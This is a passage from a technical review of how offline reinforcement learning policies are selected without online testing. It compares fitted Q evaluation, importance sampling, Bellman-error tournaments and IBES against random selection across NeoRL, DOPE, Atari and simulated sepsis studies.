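|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 2.19 | 4.35 | 4.60 |
| CRR | 4.00 | 4.56 | 4.42 |
| Working policy | 4.88 | 3.33 | 3.69 |
| Behavior cloning | 5.04 | 3.33 | 3.77 |
| PLAS | 5.23 | 6.56 | 5.56 |
| BREMEN | 5.31 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Behavior policy | 5.67 | 3.92 | 4.42 |
| BCQ | 6.08 | 6.10 | 5.85 |
| MOPO | 7.69 | 8.13 | 7.88 |
| Random actions | 8.90 | 8.48 | 8.56 |

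With online selection, CQL is clearly the best algorithm. With either estimator, its average rank drops by more than two places, and behavior cloning becomes the best of the learned methods. A company that did everything offline would have had little reason to use anything but imitation. The paper's significance test requires a gap of 1.88 between average ranks. By that test, CQL is significantly better than behavior cloning under online selection, but the difference is not significant under FQE.

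These are relative ranks, so a policy can rise without improving. The working policy is the same in every column, but its average rank goes from 4.88 to 3.33 when FQE is used to select policies, because the policies selected for other algorithms perform worse than it more often. Much of behavior cloning's rise probably has the same cause. Qin and colleagues point out that online selection also favors algorithms with many settings, since the best of many policies tends to be better than the best of a few.

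None of this shows whether the estimators beat chance, because the "random actions" row is not a random choice among trained policies. CQL would also have lost ground to behavior cloning if policies had been picked at random, and the *NeoRL* results for Hopper suggest how much. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov calculated from them that the best of 30 CQL policies returned 2,832 and a randomly chosen one would return 1,773 on average, a loss of 37%. For behavior cloning the loss is only 18%, from 2,179 to 1,794, which puts it slightly ahead. The reversal in the 52-task table could therefore come from estimators that carry no information or from somewhat informative ones.

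The wording of the conclusion changed along with the experiment. The preprint says that OPE can hardly improve selection "compared to uniform random selection". The conference paper makes the weaker claim that current methods "could hardly select the best policy", and its main text gives no mean-policy score. Qin and colleagues also remark that FQE and importance sampling fail when all the candidates are similarly poor. In that situation, missing the best policy makes little difference to performance.

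The change of candidates alone could have altered the result. Using only final policies excludes the intermediate snapshots that made up most of the preprint's candidates, and choosing within one algorithm avoids comparing CQL with MOPO. Either change might make selection easier, because there are fewer bad policies to overestimate, or harder, because the remaining policies are closer together. We therefore can't treat the 2022 paper's results on 52 tasks as either a replication or a correction of the Walker2d result.

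### Selection methods at different test budgets

In *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, Kurenkov and Kolesnikov compared several selection methods with uniform random selection across a range of online evaluation budgets. They made new datasets for three of the *NeoRL* domains (stock trading, energy storage and the industrial plant). They followed a procedure similar to NeoRL's but added no noise to the behavior policy's actions, a setup they considered closer to the stricter conditions of real systems. The candidates came from behavior cloning, CQL and TD3+BC, an offline algorithm that combines value maximization with imitation. Each algorithm got the same number of settings.

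The methods they tried use very different information:

- FQE, calculated at the initial states.
- Temporal-difference error, which measures how badly a candidate's own value function fits the logged transitions. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov included it even though Paine and colleagues had found that it performed poorly.
- Action difference, the average squared difference between the candidate's action and the logged action. It ignores rewards and simply prefers the candidates that stay closest to the behavior policy.

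No selection method was best throughout, and the preferred method changed with the budget. Random selection could perform as well as the others, especially at small budgets, and it did best on some datasets. The selection method matters most at small budgets, because a team that can test only one policy depends entirely on that choice.

Action difference often did reasonably well on the industrial and energy tasks. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov suggest that it works as a safety measure applied after training, because a policy that resembles the behavior policy is unlikely to perform much worse than it. Such a policy is also unlikely to perform much better. If this explanation is right, the method beats chance by avoiding failures, and a deployer whose current policy already does well would gain little from it.

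This evidence is less conclusive than the Walker2d table. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov show the results as curves, without an average gain over random selection across the datasets, and say that they aimed to demonstrate a way of reporting results, not to benchmark selection methods. If four equally good methods are compared on many datasets, each will come first on about a quarter of them, and even a somewhat worse method will sometimes come first. Random selection sometimes came first, but this could happen whether the other methods are slightly better on average, equally good, or slightly worse.

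The results of the same study suggest avoiding the problem by choosing an algorithm whose policies are all acceptable. On the Hopper data, behavior cloning had the highest expected return when the deployer could test one, two or three randomly selected policies. CQL overtook it only when the deployer could test more, and the expected best return among eight CQL policies was 2,391. Preferring one algorithm is also a kind of selection, but it relies on experience with other datasets and needs no estimate from the log.

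### Breakout and Seaquest

Liu and colleagues tested policy selection on two Atari video games, Breakout and Seaquest. Their data came from a public dataset that records a game-playing program's entire training. They sampled one million transitions from different stages of that training, so the data contain both clumsy and skilful play and are much more varied than the *NeoRL* datasets. They used half of the data to train CQL policies and the other half to choose among them.

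The candidates differed in two settings. One was the strength of CQL's penalty on actions missing from the data, with three levels, and the other was the number of training steps, from 50,000 to 1,000,000 in steps of 50,000. This makes 60 policies for each game, or 30 in the early-training set and 30 in the late-training set. (A caption in the paper gives 90 policies, which is the size of the candidate set in its simpler control tasks.) The random baseline left a lot of room for improvement in all four sets:

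| Candidate set | Expected regret of a random pick | Implied mean-policy score |
|---|---|---|
| Seaquest, early | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Seaquest, late | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Breakout, early | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Breakout, late | 0.62 | 0.38 |

A perfect method would have improved on a random pick by the amount in the middle column. Liu and colleagues tried three methods. The first used FQE, the second picked the candidate with the smallest estimated Bellman error, and the third used FQE to shortlist ten candidates and Bellman error to pick one of them. None consistently beat a random choice over five seeds.

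The methods failed in different ways. In the early Breakout set, the Bellman-error method tended to pick policies that had trained for only a short time, though it did better on the late sets. FQE's results depended less on the set of candidates but varied greatly with the data. Each seed in this experiment used a different set of logged games with the same candidate policies, so a deployer with another log from the same kind of source might have chosen a much better or much worse policy.

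Liu and colleagues had already guarded against FQE's worst errors by excluding any policy whose estimate exceeded the highest possible return by more than 100, because they assumed FQE had diverged in those cases. They had no comparable way to choose FQE's network, so they fixed its design in advance, as Qin and colleagues had done with FQE's settings.

The paper also reports Kendall rank correlations between FQE estimates and true performance of 0.12 on Seaquest and 0.02 on Breakout, which means FQE put about 56% and 51% of pairs in the right order. These correlations may understate how well FQE ranked policies. Each data point combines a policy with one of the five datasets, so about four in five pairs compare estimates from different datasets. If FQE generally gave higher values on one dataset than on another, many of those pairs would be in the wrong order even if FQE ranked policies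 well within each dataset. A deployer has only one dataset and needs only the ordering within it. The regret results don't have this problem, because each seed's choice uses a single dataset.

The experiment used only two games, one training algorithm and five seeds, so it cannot measure a small effect. If a method's results vary as much from seed to seed as random picks do in the ten-policy example, the standard error of its average improvement is 0.13, and a real improvement of 0.2 could easily go unnoticed. The results do rule out perfect or nearly perfect selection, which would have been obvious.

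In the same paper's simple control tasks, where Liu and colleagues collected data with the candidate policies themselves, FQE had low regret given enough episodes. They suspect that it did poorly on Atari because the data, though varied, did not cover what all the candidates would do.

### A neighboring case: robot policies trained by imitation

Developers who train robots by imitation face a similar choice, because each training run produces several saved policies, or checkpoints, and trials on a real robot are slow. *RACE* (Kim, Nah and Lee, 2026) tested several ways to rank 12 checkpoints from each training run without executing them, on eight simulated manipulation tasks with ten training seeds each. The methods included the two usual ones, validation loss (the training objective calculated on held-out episodes) and the mean squared error of the predicted actions. Neither estimates a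 return, so this is a test of offline selection but not of OPE. A random ordering would put the best of the 12 checkpoints first with probability 1/12, or 0.08, and in the top five with probability 5/12, or 0.42.

The team repeated the ranking with three kinds of successful held-out episodes: the original demonstrations, episodes produced by a trained policy, and such episodes with added noise.

| Criterion and held-out episodes | Best ranked first | Best in top five | Normalized regret |
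|---|---|---|---|
| Random ordering | 0.08 | 0.42 | depends on the checkpoints |
| Validation loss, demonstrations | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| Validation loss, policy episodes | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Validation loss, noisy policy episodes | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.61 |
| Squared error, demonstrations | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Squared error, policy episodes | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Squared error, noisy policy episodes | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

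The validation loss did much better than chance on the demonstrations and much worse than chance on the noisy episodes. On the noisy episodes, the 95% interval for the probability of finding the best checkpoint in the top five was 0.01 to 0.19, far below the 0.42 expected by chance. Both tests used the same checkpoints and differed only in the held-out data. The squared error showed the opposite pattern and did best on the noisy episodes. Testing either criterion on only one kind of data would have led to the wrong conclusion about another kind.

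A criterion can find the best checkpoint less often than chance and still pick checkpoints with a higher average success rate than a random choice would. On policy episodes, the validation loss ranked the best checkpoint first only 3% of the time, but its normalized regret was 0.40. If the checkpoints' success rates were evenly spaced, a random pick would have a regret of 0.50, so the validation loss would have beaten chance by avoiding the worst checkpoints. If most checkpoints were close to the best, a random pick would have a regret below 0.40. We would need the checkpoints' average success rate to know whether the validation loss beat a random pick.

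Other recent work evaluates estimators by how accurate their values are, which does not show whether they can pick the best policy. In *RoboFQE*, Deng, Shin and colleagues (2026) applied FQE to robot policies that work from camera images. On their longest set of simulated tasks, they reported an error of 5.63% in estimated returns, against 54.4% for the strongest learned simulator. But if a developer's candidates all succeed between 88% and 92% of the time, an error of about 5% could still put them in any order.

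### Worse than random, no reliable difference, and missing the best policy

The Walker2d experiment is good evidence that choosing by estimate can be worse than choosing at random. The policy with the highest estimate fell short by an average of 0.31 on the low-quality data, 0.37 on the medium and 0.34 on the high, so no single dataset was responsible. The conclusion applies to FQE with the settings that Qin and colleagues used, on narrow data from one simulated robot. The rank correlation was close to zero, so the experiment gives no reason to think that the policy with the lowest estimate would be a good choice either.

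The Atari and industrial experiments found no reliable difference between using offline estimates and choosing at random, though the estimates could still help or harm slightly. In such conditions, they give a deployer little protection against choosing a poor policy. FQE also took about 12 hours per task and seed on the large computing cluster that Qin and colleagues used.

Missing the best policy is a much milder failing than doing no better than chance. In the earlier example of ten evenly spaced policies, a method that always chose the second-best would never find the best one, but it would score 0.9, while a random pick averages 0.55. With hundreds of candidates, many of them nearly equal, even a very useful method would rarely identify the best. In the 52-task *NeoRL* study, the estimators fell well short of online selection, which is a failing of this milder kind. Finding out whether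 they also fell short of chance would require comparing the true return of each chosen policy with the average return of the candidates from the same algorithm.

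## Experiments in which offline estimates ranked policies well

FQE put candidates in nearly the right order in some studies, including on some tasks much harder than *NeoRL*'s walking experiment, where it chose some of the worst available policies. Paine and colleagues reported the most favorable results, using 256 policies per task. Their results also show that FQE's ranking accuracy depends heavily on the algorithm that trained the candidates.

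### Ten control tasks

Four of the ten tasks were fairly simple, such as swinging a pole upright on a moving cart. In another four, a robot arm had to handle objects visible only through two cameras. In the last two, a humanoid with 56 degrees of freedom had to travel along a corridor or across gaps, using images from its own viewpoint. The logs came from entire online training runs, so they contained failures as well as successes. They ranged from 100 episodes for the cart task to 16,000 for each humanoid task.

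Behavior cloning, critic regularized regression (CRR) and D4PG learned their value functions in the same way here and differed only in how they updated the policy, so any difference in how well FQE ranks their policies should come from that update. D4PG is the only one of the three without a mechanism that keeps its policies near the logged actions.

For behavior cloning and CRR, FQE's values at the initial states had a rank correlation above 0.9 with the true values on most tasks. For D4PG on the humanoid tasks the correlation was low, and so was the correlation across all 256 policies together. The value functions learned during training did even worse there, overestimating D4PG so much that it looked like the best algorithm when it was the worst. Running FQE after training greatly reduced this overestimation but did not remove it for D4PG.

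Paine and colleagues also tried a statistic that compares a policy's estimated values on successful episodes with those on all episodes. It ranked policies less well than FQE's initial-state values on nearly every task, even though they tried several definitions of success and kept the one that worked best.

Luck is unlikely to explain correlations above 0.9. If the 64 policies from behavior cloning were ranked at random, the rank correlation would have a standard deviation of 1/√63, or about 0.13. Many of these policies differed only in training length and probably behaved alike, but even if each group of eight counted as one policy, the standard deviation would be 0.38, and correlations this high on most of ten tasks would still be very unlikely.

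A correlation of 0.9 still does not guarantee a good first choice. If an estimator puts the worst of N policies first and orders the rest correctly, the rank correlation is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6}{N+1}$$

For ten policies this gives the 0.45 of the earlier example, but for 64 policies it gives 0.91.

For behavior cloning and CRR, regret@5 was usually far below the regret of the median policy and often close to zero, so the five policies with the highest estimates usually included one near the best. D4PG's regret@5 was also often low. These results strongly support using FQE to draw up a shortlist, but they are weaker evidence for relying on the top-ranked policy alone.

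### Did FQE's settings depend on online tests?

Paine and colleagues took FQE's settings from the defaults of an existing CRR program and used them on all ten tasks. They varied only the number of training steps, on the simple control tasks, and this made little difference except that the estimates for D4PG on the cart eventually diverged. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* objects that this procedure required online tuning of FQE's own settings and so was not fully offline, but that seems too strong a description of the experiment.

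Online results may still have influenced the defaults. They came from an algorithm whose developers had used the same robot-arm datasets, so they may suit these tasks better than a new one. With the same defaults, FQE fell below the mean-policy score on all nine Walker2d datasets. Paine and colleagues describe choosing FQE's settings as an open problem.

A further objection in the same paper, and a harder one to answer, is that the method does not indicate when the data are too sparse for a reliable estimate. On the humanoid tasks, a developer who had trained only D4PG policies would have received a ranking that looked as definite as the ones for behavior cloning.

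### The DOPE benchmark

A year later, Fu and colleagues released Deep Off-Policy Evaluation (DOPE), a benchmark that compares many estimators on the same policies. Its two families of tasks are named after the public dataset collections they use.

The RL Unplugged family has nine tasks, from the cart to a running humanoid. Its logs record online training and so cover many situations, and its candidates are policies that four offline algorithms learned from those logs. In the D4RL family, the logs come from sources as different as random exploration, human demonstrations and expert controllers. Most candidates are snapshots of an online training run that never used the log, typically 11 per environment, ranging from random to expert performance. A candidate may therefore behave very differently from anything in the data.

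Fu and colleagues tested eight estimators on the first family and tabulated results for five of them on the second. Two of the eight, DICE and the variational power method, are relatives of importance sampling. They estimate how much more often a candidate would visit each state and action than the log does, which avoids multiplying a weight for every step. The table gives medians over the tasks in each family:

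| Estimator | RL Unplugged rank correlation | RL Unplugged regret@5 | D4RL rank correlation | D4RL regret@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned simulator, predicting one state variable at a time | 0.90 | 0.04 | – | – |
| FQE, squared error | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| FQE, predicting a distribution of returns | 0.69 | 0.11 | – | – |
| Learned simulator, predicting all variables at once | 0.64 | 0.24 | – | – |
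| Doubly robust | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Variational power method | 0.01 | 0.41 | −0.05 | 0.28 |
| DICE | −0.11 | 0.44 | −0.19 | 0.38 |
| Importance sampling | −0.17 | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

On the first family, learned simulators and FQE ranked policies well, but the importance-weighting methods did not. On the second family, every estimator's median correlation was below 0.3. Fu and colleagues give summary figures of 0.69 for the first family and 0.25 for the second.

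On some tasks, the estimators' results were very different from their medians. Importance sampling had the worst median on RL Unplugged but a correlation of 0.91 on the running humanoid, where squared-error FQE had −0.02. On a task in which a robot arm inserts a peg, six of the eight estimators had negative correlations. The best simulator had a correlation of −0.33 and a regret@5 of 0.85 on the similar task of inserting a ball. When this simulator did badly, it tended to give all the policies similar values, which a deployer could notice from the estimates alone. When FQE did badly, it tended to greatly overestimate poor policies, and a deployer would need more than the estimates to detect that.

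### What a random pick would have scored on DOPE

Fu and colleagues report no random baseline. The regret figures alone are not enough to calculate one, but we can do so under different assumptions about the candidate policies.

If a large set of candidates had evenly spaced values, a random shortlist of five would have an expected regret of about 0.16. The best simulator (0.04) and distributional FQE (0.11) would do better than that, but squared-error FQE (0.30) would do worse, despite its rank correlation of 0.70. If instead only one policy in ten worked and the rest were worthless, a random shortlist would have an expected regret of about 0.58, and every estimator in the table would beat it. The simulator's advantage over chance depends least on how the values are distributed, because a random shortlist could match 0.04 only if roughly half the candidates were close to the best.

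For D4RL, all five estimators would comfortably beat a regret of 0.5, which is what a random pick would have if the policies were evenly spaced. A random pick probably does better than that, because training often improves a policy quickly and then levels off, which would leave many snapshots near the top. The variational power method gives a rough estimate of how much better, since its rankings carried almost no information (median correlation of −0.05). Its median regret was 0.28, and FQE's was only slightly lower at 0.24.

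### A pre-trained simulator on the same benchmark

In *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested a newer learned simulator on 15 of the D4RL datasets, covering the simulated robots HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. They first trained it on more than a million episodes from 80 other environments to teach it how moving bodies behave in general, then adapted it to each dataset. They wanted it to better predict the results of actions missing from the log.

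The method had a lower average error and a higher rank correlation than every method Yin and colleagues compared it with, including those in the original benchmark, but its first choice of policy was slightly worse, as measured by regret@1. They suspect this is because it cannot predict a reward outside the range in its training data. This limit could hide the advantage of a policy that earns more than anything in the log, which is the kind a developer most wants to find.

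The extra training data helped only with a suitable network. Pre-training a standard ensemble of simpler networks on the same episodes made its estimates on the benchmark worse.

### Simulated sepsis treatment

Tang and Wiens studied a problem closer to those hospitals face, using a crude simulator of patients with sepsis. The state records four vital signs, whether the patient has diabetes, and the current treatments. At each step the policy decides whether to give antibiotics, drugs that raise blood pressure, and mechanical ventilation, so there are eight possible actions. An episode earns a reward of 1 if the patient survives and −1 if the patient dies. In the main experiment, the log held 10,000 episodes for training and another 10,000 for validation, all with treatments chosen at random.

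The team trained 96 policies with different network sizes, learning rates and numbers of training rounds, and repeated everything ten times. They calculated each policy's true value exactly from the simulator's probabilities. The average rank correlations were:

| Estimator | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| FQE | 0.89 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.74 |
| Learned simulator | 0.66 |
| Doubly robust, using FQE | 0.64 |
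| Value estimates left over from training | between −0.3 and 0.3 |
| Temporal-difference error | between −0.3 and 0.3 |

FQE and weighted importance sampling also had the lowest regret for a single pick, while the doubly robust estimator sometimes had a regret above 0.5. The learned simulator gave nearly every policy a value close to 0 but still ordered them moderately well. Weighted importance sampling gave good policies estimates scattered over almost the whole range from −1 to 1, but it separated policies worth more than 0 from those worth less.

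With shortlists of five or ten policies, all four estimators had regret near zero, and the best policy was frequently on the list. A random list would include the best of the 96 policies only about 5% of the time if it had five policies, and 10% if it had ten. This is good evidence that the estimators helped identify the best policy, regardless of how the policies' values are spread. It doesn't show how much reward they added, since a random list might also contain a policy nearly as good as the best.

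To reduce the number of FQE runs, Tang and Wiens propose two stages:

1. Estimate all the candidates by weighted importance sampling, which is much cheaper.
2. Keep the candidates with the highest estimates, run FQE on those alone, and choose the one that FQE rates highest.

Keeping 24 of the 96 policies cut the number of FQE runs by three quarters, and regret was the same as or slightly lower than with FQE on all 96. This approach also did better than the doubly robust estimator.

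How much the first stage contributed is less clear. Tang and Wiens derive the probability that a random list of A policies out of C includes at least one of the B best:

$$1-\frac{(C-A)!\,(C-B)!}{C!\,(C-A-B)!}\qquad\text{for }A+B\le C$$

A random 24 of the 96 policies would include the best one only 25% of the time, but would include at least one of the ten best about 95% of the time. If those ten are close in value, running FQE on a random 24 would also work well. The baselines in the experiments were the two estimators alone, averages of their scores or ranks, and the doubly robust estimator. A random first stage would have tested the screening harder than these baselines did.

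### How these designs differ from the unfavorable ones

The favorable and unfavorable experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Experiment | Candidates | Logged data | Baseline reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten control tasks | Trained on the log, two of three algorithms staying close to it | Whole course of online training | Median policy |
| DOPE, RL Unplugged | Trained on the log by four algorithms | Whole course of online training | None |
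| DOPE, D4RL | Mostly trained online without the log | From random exploration to expert control | None |
| Sepsis | Trained on the log, with no constraint to stay close | Random treatments | None |
| Walker2d in *NeoRL* | Trained on the log by several algorithms | Narrow, from one controller with added noise | Mean-policy score |
| Atari | Trained on the log by conservative Q-learning | Whole course of one program's training | Uniform random selection |

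**Closeness to the behavior policy.** The ten control tasks test whether policies closer to the behavior policy are easier to rank, because the data and the value objective stayed the same while the policy update changed. Policies trained to stay close were easier to rank. But the D4PG policies, which were not trained this way, were also worse on the humanoid tasks, and Paine and colleagues noticed that better policies tended to be less overestimated, so quality may account for part of the effect. Closeness is not always necessary. FQE ranked the sepsis policies well even though there was no reason to expect them to resemble random treatment, probably because random treatment had tried every action in a wide range of states. A constraint in the training algorithm is also not enough to ensure good ranking, since *NeoRL*'s candidates included policies from algorithms designed to stay near the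 data.

The gap between DOPE's RL Unplugged and D4RL results can't be attributed to a single cause. The D4RL candidates are less like the behavior policy, the D4RL logs often have less coverage, and the tasks and numbers of candidates also differ.

**Coverage.** Two of the studies, including Tang and Wiens's, evaluated the same candidate policies on different logged data. Tang and Wiens replaced the random treatments in the validation data with those of a nearly optimal policy that acted at random 10% of the time, and regret rose only slightly. This was a mild restriction on coverage, because the simulator started patients in hundreds of different conditions regardless of the policy. Using fewer validation episodes also generally raised regret, and with 500 episodes the two-stage procedure no longer matched FQE.

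In a much harsher test from the D4RL family, a simulated hand moves a ball to a target, and each dataset comes with the same 11 policies. With a small set of human demonstrations, FQE's pick had a regret of 0.17. With about a hundred times as much data from an expert controller, its regret was 1.00, meaning that it chose the worst policy. Importance sampling improved instead, from a regret of 0.63 on the human data to 0.18 on the expert data. On HalfCheetah, FQE did better with expert data (0.12) than with data from a random policy (0.37), even though random behavior normally gives broader coverage. These comparisons show that whether selection works can depend on the dataset, but they don't support a rule that broader data are better.

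Narrow data may have caused the failure on *NeoRL*, but nobody has tested this by ranking the same candidates with a broader dataset. On Atari, FQE didn't reliably beat chance even though the data were varied.

FQE's picks for Walker2d had much lower regret in DOPE than in *NeoRL*. The average was 0.20 on DOPE's five D4RL datasets and 0.91 on *NeoRL*'s nine. The average rank correlation was close to zero in both (0.11 and −0.005), so FQE did not succeed on DOPE by ordering the whole set correctly. One possible reason for the difference in regret is that *NeoRL* had hundreds of candidates and DOPE had 11, and a larger set offers more chances for a bad policy to receive a very high estimate. Another is that *NeoRL*'s policies were trained on the same log that FQE used. The two teams also ran FQE differently, and a random pick from DOPE's 11 snapshots may have had low regret as well.

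**Spread of true values.** None of these studies varied the spread while holding everything else fixed. A wide spread should make ranking easier, and the choice of candidates nearly guaranteed one in the favorable experiments. Paine and colleagues used learning rates that differed by a factor of 100, and some of the sepsis policies were trained for one round and others for 32. As in the earlier example with ten failed policies, an estimator can rank such a set well largely by recognizing the bad ones. But a wide spread is not enough. The Walker2d candidates in *NeoRL* also ranged from very poor to better than the working policy, and FQE picked from among the worst.

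The studies that compared estimates with a random choice, on Walker2d, Atari games and the industrial tasks, all had unfavorable results, and none of the favorable studies reported that comparison. Some of the disagreement could therefore come from reporting, but that cannot explain the near-zero regrets and high correlations on the control and sepsis tasks, or FQE's scores near the bottom of the range on Walker2d. For the results in between, such as FQE's on D4RL, the candidates' mean true value would show whether the estimates beat a random choice. Reporting it would require no further measurements, because these teams had all measured the true value of each candidate.

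## Selection methods built to do better, and how they were tested

FQE's own settings are hard to choose from a log, and several research groups have tried to avoid this problem. Some check value functions against the log without running FQE. Others use the log to choose among several FQE runs, combine different estimators, or make better use of a small dataset. Only some compared their method with a random choice.

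### The Bellman error as a test

Many offline RL algorithms train a value function along with the policy. In tasks with a few discrete actions, the policy often just takes the action with the highest value. The optimal values q* satisfy the Bellman equation:

$$q^*(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'}q^*(s',a')\big]$$

A candidate function's *Bellman error* is the average squared difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation over the logged states and actions. Choosing the function with the smallest Bellman error avoids FQE's repeated regressions.

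The log usually contains only one outcome for each state and action, so a developer has to estimate the expectation. The simplest way is to compute the temporal-difference (TD) error, r + γ max q(s′,a′) − q(s,a), for each transition and average the squares. This can favor wrong values when outcomes are random. Suppose every episode starts in the same state and moves with equal probability to a lucky state, which gives a reward of 10, or an unlucky state, which gives 0. There is only one action and no discounting.

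| Value function | First state | Lucky state | Unlucky state | Mean squared TD error | Bellman error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5 | 10 | 0 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Compressed | 5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 3.125 |

The correct function has a TD error of 5 or −5 on every first step, because each outcome is above or below the average. The compressed function's TD errors there are smaller by enough to outweigh its mistakes on the second step. Choosing the function with the lowest squared TD error therefore gives the wrong one, however large the log is.

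Even the exact Bellman error can lead to the wrong policy. Liu and colleagues give the example of a function q₁ that equals 100 times the optimal values. Multiplying every value by 100 doesn't change which action has the highest value, so q₁'s policy is optimal. But the two sides of the Bellman equation differ by 99 times the reward, so if every reward is 1, the Bellman error, which squares this difference, is 9,801. A second function, q₂, equals the optimal values plus some random noise. It has a much lower Bellman error, although the noise may change which action looks best. A method that minimizes Bellman error picks q₂ even with unlimited data, unless the candidate set also contains a function closer to the optimal values, which a deployer usually can't check.

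### A tournament between value functions

In *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang and Jiang turned an earlier theoretical algorithm, the batch value-function tournament (BVFT), into a practical method. It deals with luck by averaging over similar transitions, and uses the candidates themselves to decide which transitions are similar. To score a function Qᵢ:

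1. Pair it with another candidate, Qⱼ, and round the values of both to a fixed resolution.
2. Put logged state-action pairs into the same group if they have the same rounded value under Qᵢ and the same rounded value under Qⱼ.
3. Average the targets r + γ max Qᵢ(s′,a′) within each group.
4. Compute the root-mean-square difference between Qᵢ and the average target of its group.
5. Repeat with every other candidate as Qⱼ, and keep the largest difference as the score of Qᵢ.

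The method selects the function with the lowest score. In the example above, all visits to the first state fall into one group, where the correct function's targets average 5, so the random variation cancels out. If one candidate is q*, its score is zero apart from rounding and sampling error, because it is constant within every group. Every other candidate is paired with q* once, and with enough varied data that comparison reveals the candidate's errors.

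The result depends on the resolution. If it is so fine that each group contains a single transition, nothing gets averaged and the score reduces to squared TD error. If it is too coarse, the groups mix states with different values. Zhang and Jiang try a range of resolutions and use the one with the lowest loss. In their tests, this rule did almost as well as the best fixed resolution chosen afterwards from the true results. The number of pairings grows with the square of the number of candidates, so ten need about a hundred comparisons and 256 need about 65,000.

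The tests of BVFT covered five Atari games and four simple control problems. Each of the 200 or 300 runs drew 10 or 15 policies from a larger pool and, usually, 50,000 logged transitions. The comparison methods were a random ranking, squared TD error, and the average value that each policy's value function predicts on the logged data. BVFT almost always beat squared TD error by a wide margin. Choosing the highest average value worked well on some tasks, such as Pong, but failed badly on Seaquest and Acrobot (swinging up a two-part pendulum). FQE matched BVFT on Atari when it had a million transitions, but BVFT did nearly as well with about a twentieth of the data.

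The paper charts the comparison with random ranking but does not give an average gain. Its hundreds of runs cover only five games and four control problems, so the sample of tasks is still small.

BVFT showed little advantage over squared TD error in two later studies. It performed about as well as squared TD error in the control tasks that Liu and colleagues used. The two methods also mostly coincided in a 2025 study of Hopper with 3,200 transitions (described below), probably because small logs leave most groups with only one transition. The large advantage that Zhang and Jiang found may therefore depend on having more data or on the kind of candidates.

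### When the value function does not match the policy

BVFT failed on three simulated robots with continuous actions (HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d), where no tuning-free method consistently beat a random ranking. Algorithms for such tasks train the policy and its value function as separate networks. Zhang and Jiang often saw the policy settle long before the value function became accurate, in which case testing the value function reveals little about the policy.

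The first change was to use the policy's own action instead of the best action in the step 3 target. The score then measured whether a function gives the correct values for its policy. A terrible policy with accurate values would get a perfect score, so the second change was to subtract a multiple of the average predicted value from the score. This did not help much, because the value functions were still poor.

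They then discarded the trained value functions and ran FQE on each policy. The results improved greatly, but simply ranking the policies by their FQE values worked equally well, so FQE deserved most of the credit. The tournament proved more useful for choosing FQE's settings:

1. Run FQE on each policy several times with different settings.
2. For each policy, use the tournament to pick the FQE run whose values fit the log best.
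3. Rank the policies by the values from the chosen runs.

The tournament did about as well as the best single FQE configuration, or better, without using information about which configuration had produced which values. On all three robots, it also estimated policy values more accurately than any fixed configuration. The remaining drawback is the data and computation required. FQE used a million transitions here, while the tournament used 50,000, and each extra configuration requires another FQE run for every policy. The developer must still choose which configurations to try, and the tournament can't find a good one if the list contains none.

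### Predicting the Bellman error by regression

Liu and colleagues proposed Identifiable Bellman Error Selection (IBES), which averages out luck by regression instead of grouping. For each candidate function q, the procedure is:

1. Compute the TD error δ on every logged transition.
2. Train several networks of different sizes to predict δ from the state and action.
3. Keep the network g with the lowest prediction error on held-out transitions.
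4. Estimate the Bellman error as the average of 2gδ − g² over the logged transitions.

The candidate with the smallest estimate wins. To see why the formula works, let b(s,a) be the average TD error for a given state and action, so that the Bellman error is the average of b². For a fixed g, luck in individual outcomes cancels and

$$\mathbb{E}[2g\delta-g^2]=\mathbb{E}[2gb-g^2]=\mathbb{E}[b^2]-\mathbb{E}[(g-b)^2]$$

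If g predicts b perfectly, the last term is zero and the estimate is exact. A network that is too simple misses part of b and makes a bad candidate look better than it is. A network that memorizes the training transitions has g = δ, which turns the estimate back into the squared TD error. The right size lies in between, and it can be chosen using held-out data because the targets don't change during the regression. FQE can't be checked this way because each round produces the targets for the next.

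The tests used Acrobot and Cartpole, in which a cart balances a pole. Each had an ordinary version and a random version in which the environment sometimes repeated the previous action. Liu and colleagues trained 90 candidate policies with conservative Q-learning under different settings. Each result was an average over ten runs with fresh selection data, and the baselines included choosing a policy at random.

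IBES had the lowest regret of the Bellman-error methods and needed less data than the others, though they all reached the same regret once the log was large enough. An earlier method predicted the whole target, but predicting the TD error worked better. A good candidate's Bellman error is close to zero everywhere, which even a small network can learn. In the random versions, choosing among four network sizes did at least as well as always using 32 or 256 hidden units, and 32 units did poorly even with a large log.

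How IBES compared with FQE depended on the data. One dataset came from running a mixture of all the candidates, and another also included episodes from a nearly optimal policy. With about 1,000 episodes, FQE had low regret when the data were varied and had good coverage, while IBES benefited from the nearly optimal episodes, especially on Cartpole. With fewer episodes, IBES often did better than FQE.

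Because FQE's failures often came from overestimating one candidate, the team also tried using FQE to shortlist ten policies and IBES to choose among them. This combination did consistently well, and better than either method alone. But if the 90 candidates were evenly spaced in value, the best of ten chosen at random would have an expected regret of only 0.08. Running IBES on ten random candidates would show how much FQE's shortlist contributes.

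These conditions were unusually favorable. A thousand episodes from a mixture of 90 policies contain about 11 from each. If the log recorded which policy produced each episode, a developer could simply average each candidate's returns. Real logs rarely contain any episodes from the candidates. When Liu and colleagues used existing Atari data instead, neither FQE nor IBES consistently beat a random choice.

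### Choosing which value estimate to trust

Two more methods choose among several value estimates for the same policy. A developer could apply either method to each candidate policy and then rank the candidates by the chosen estimates.

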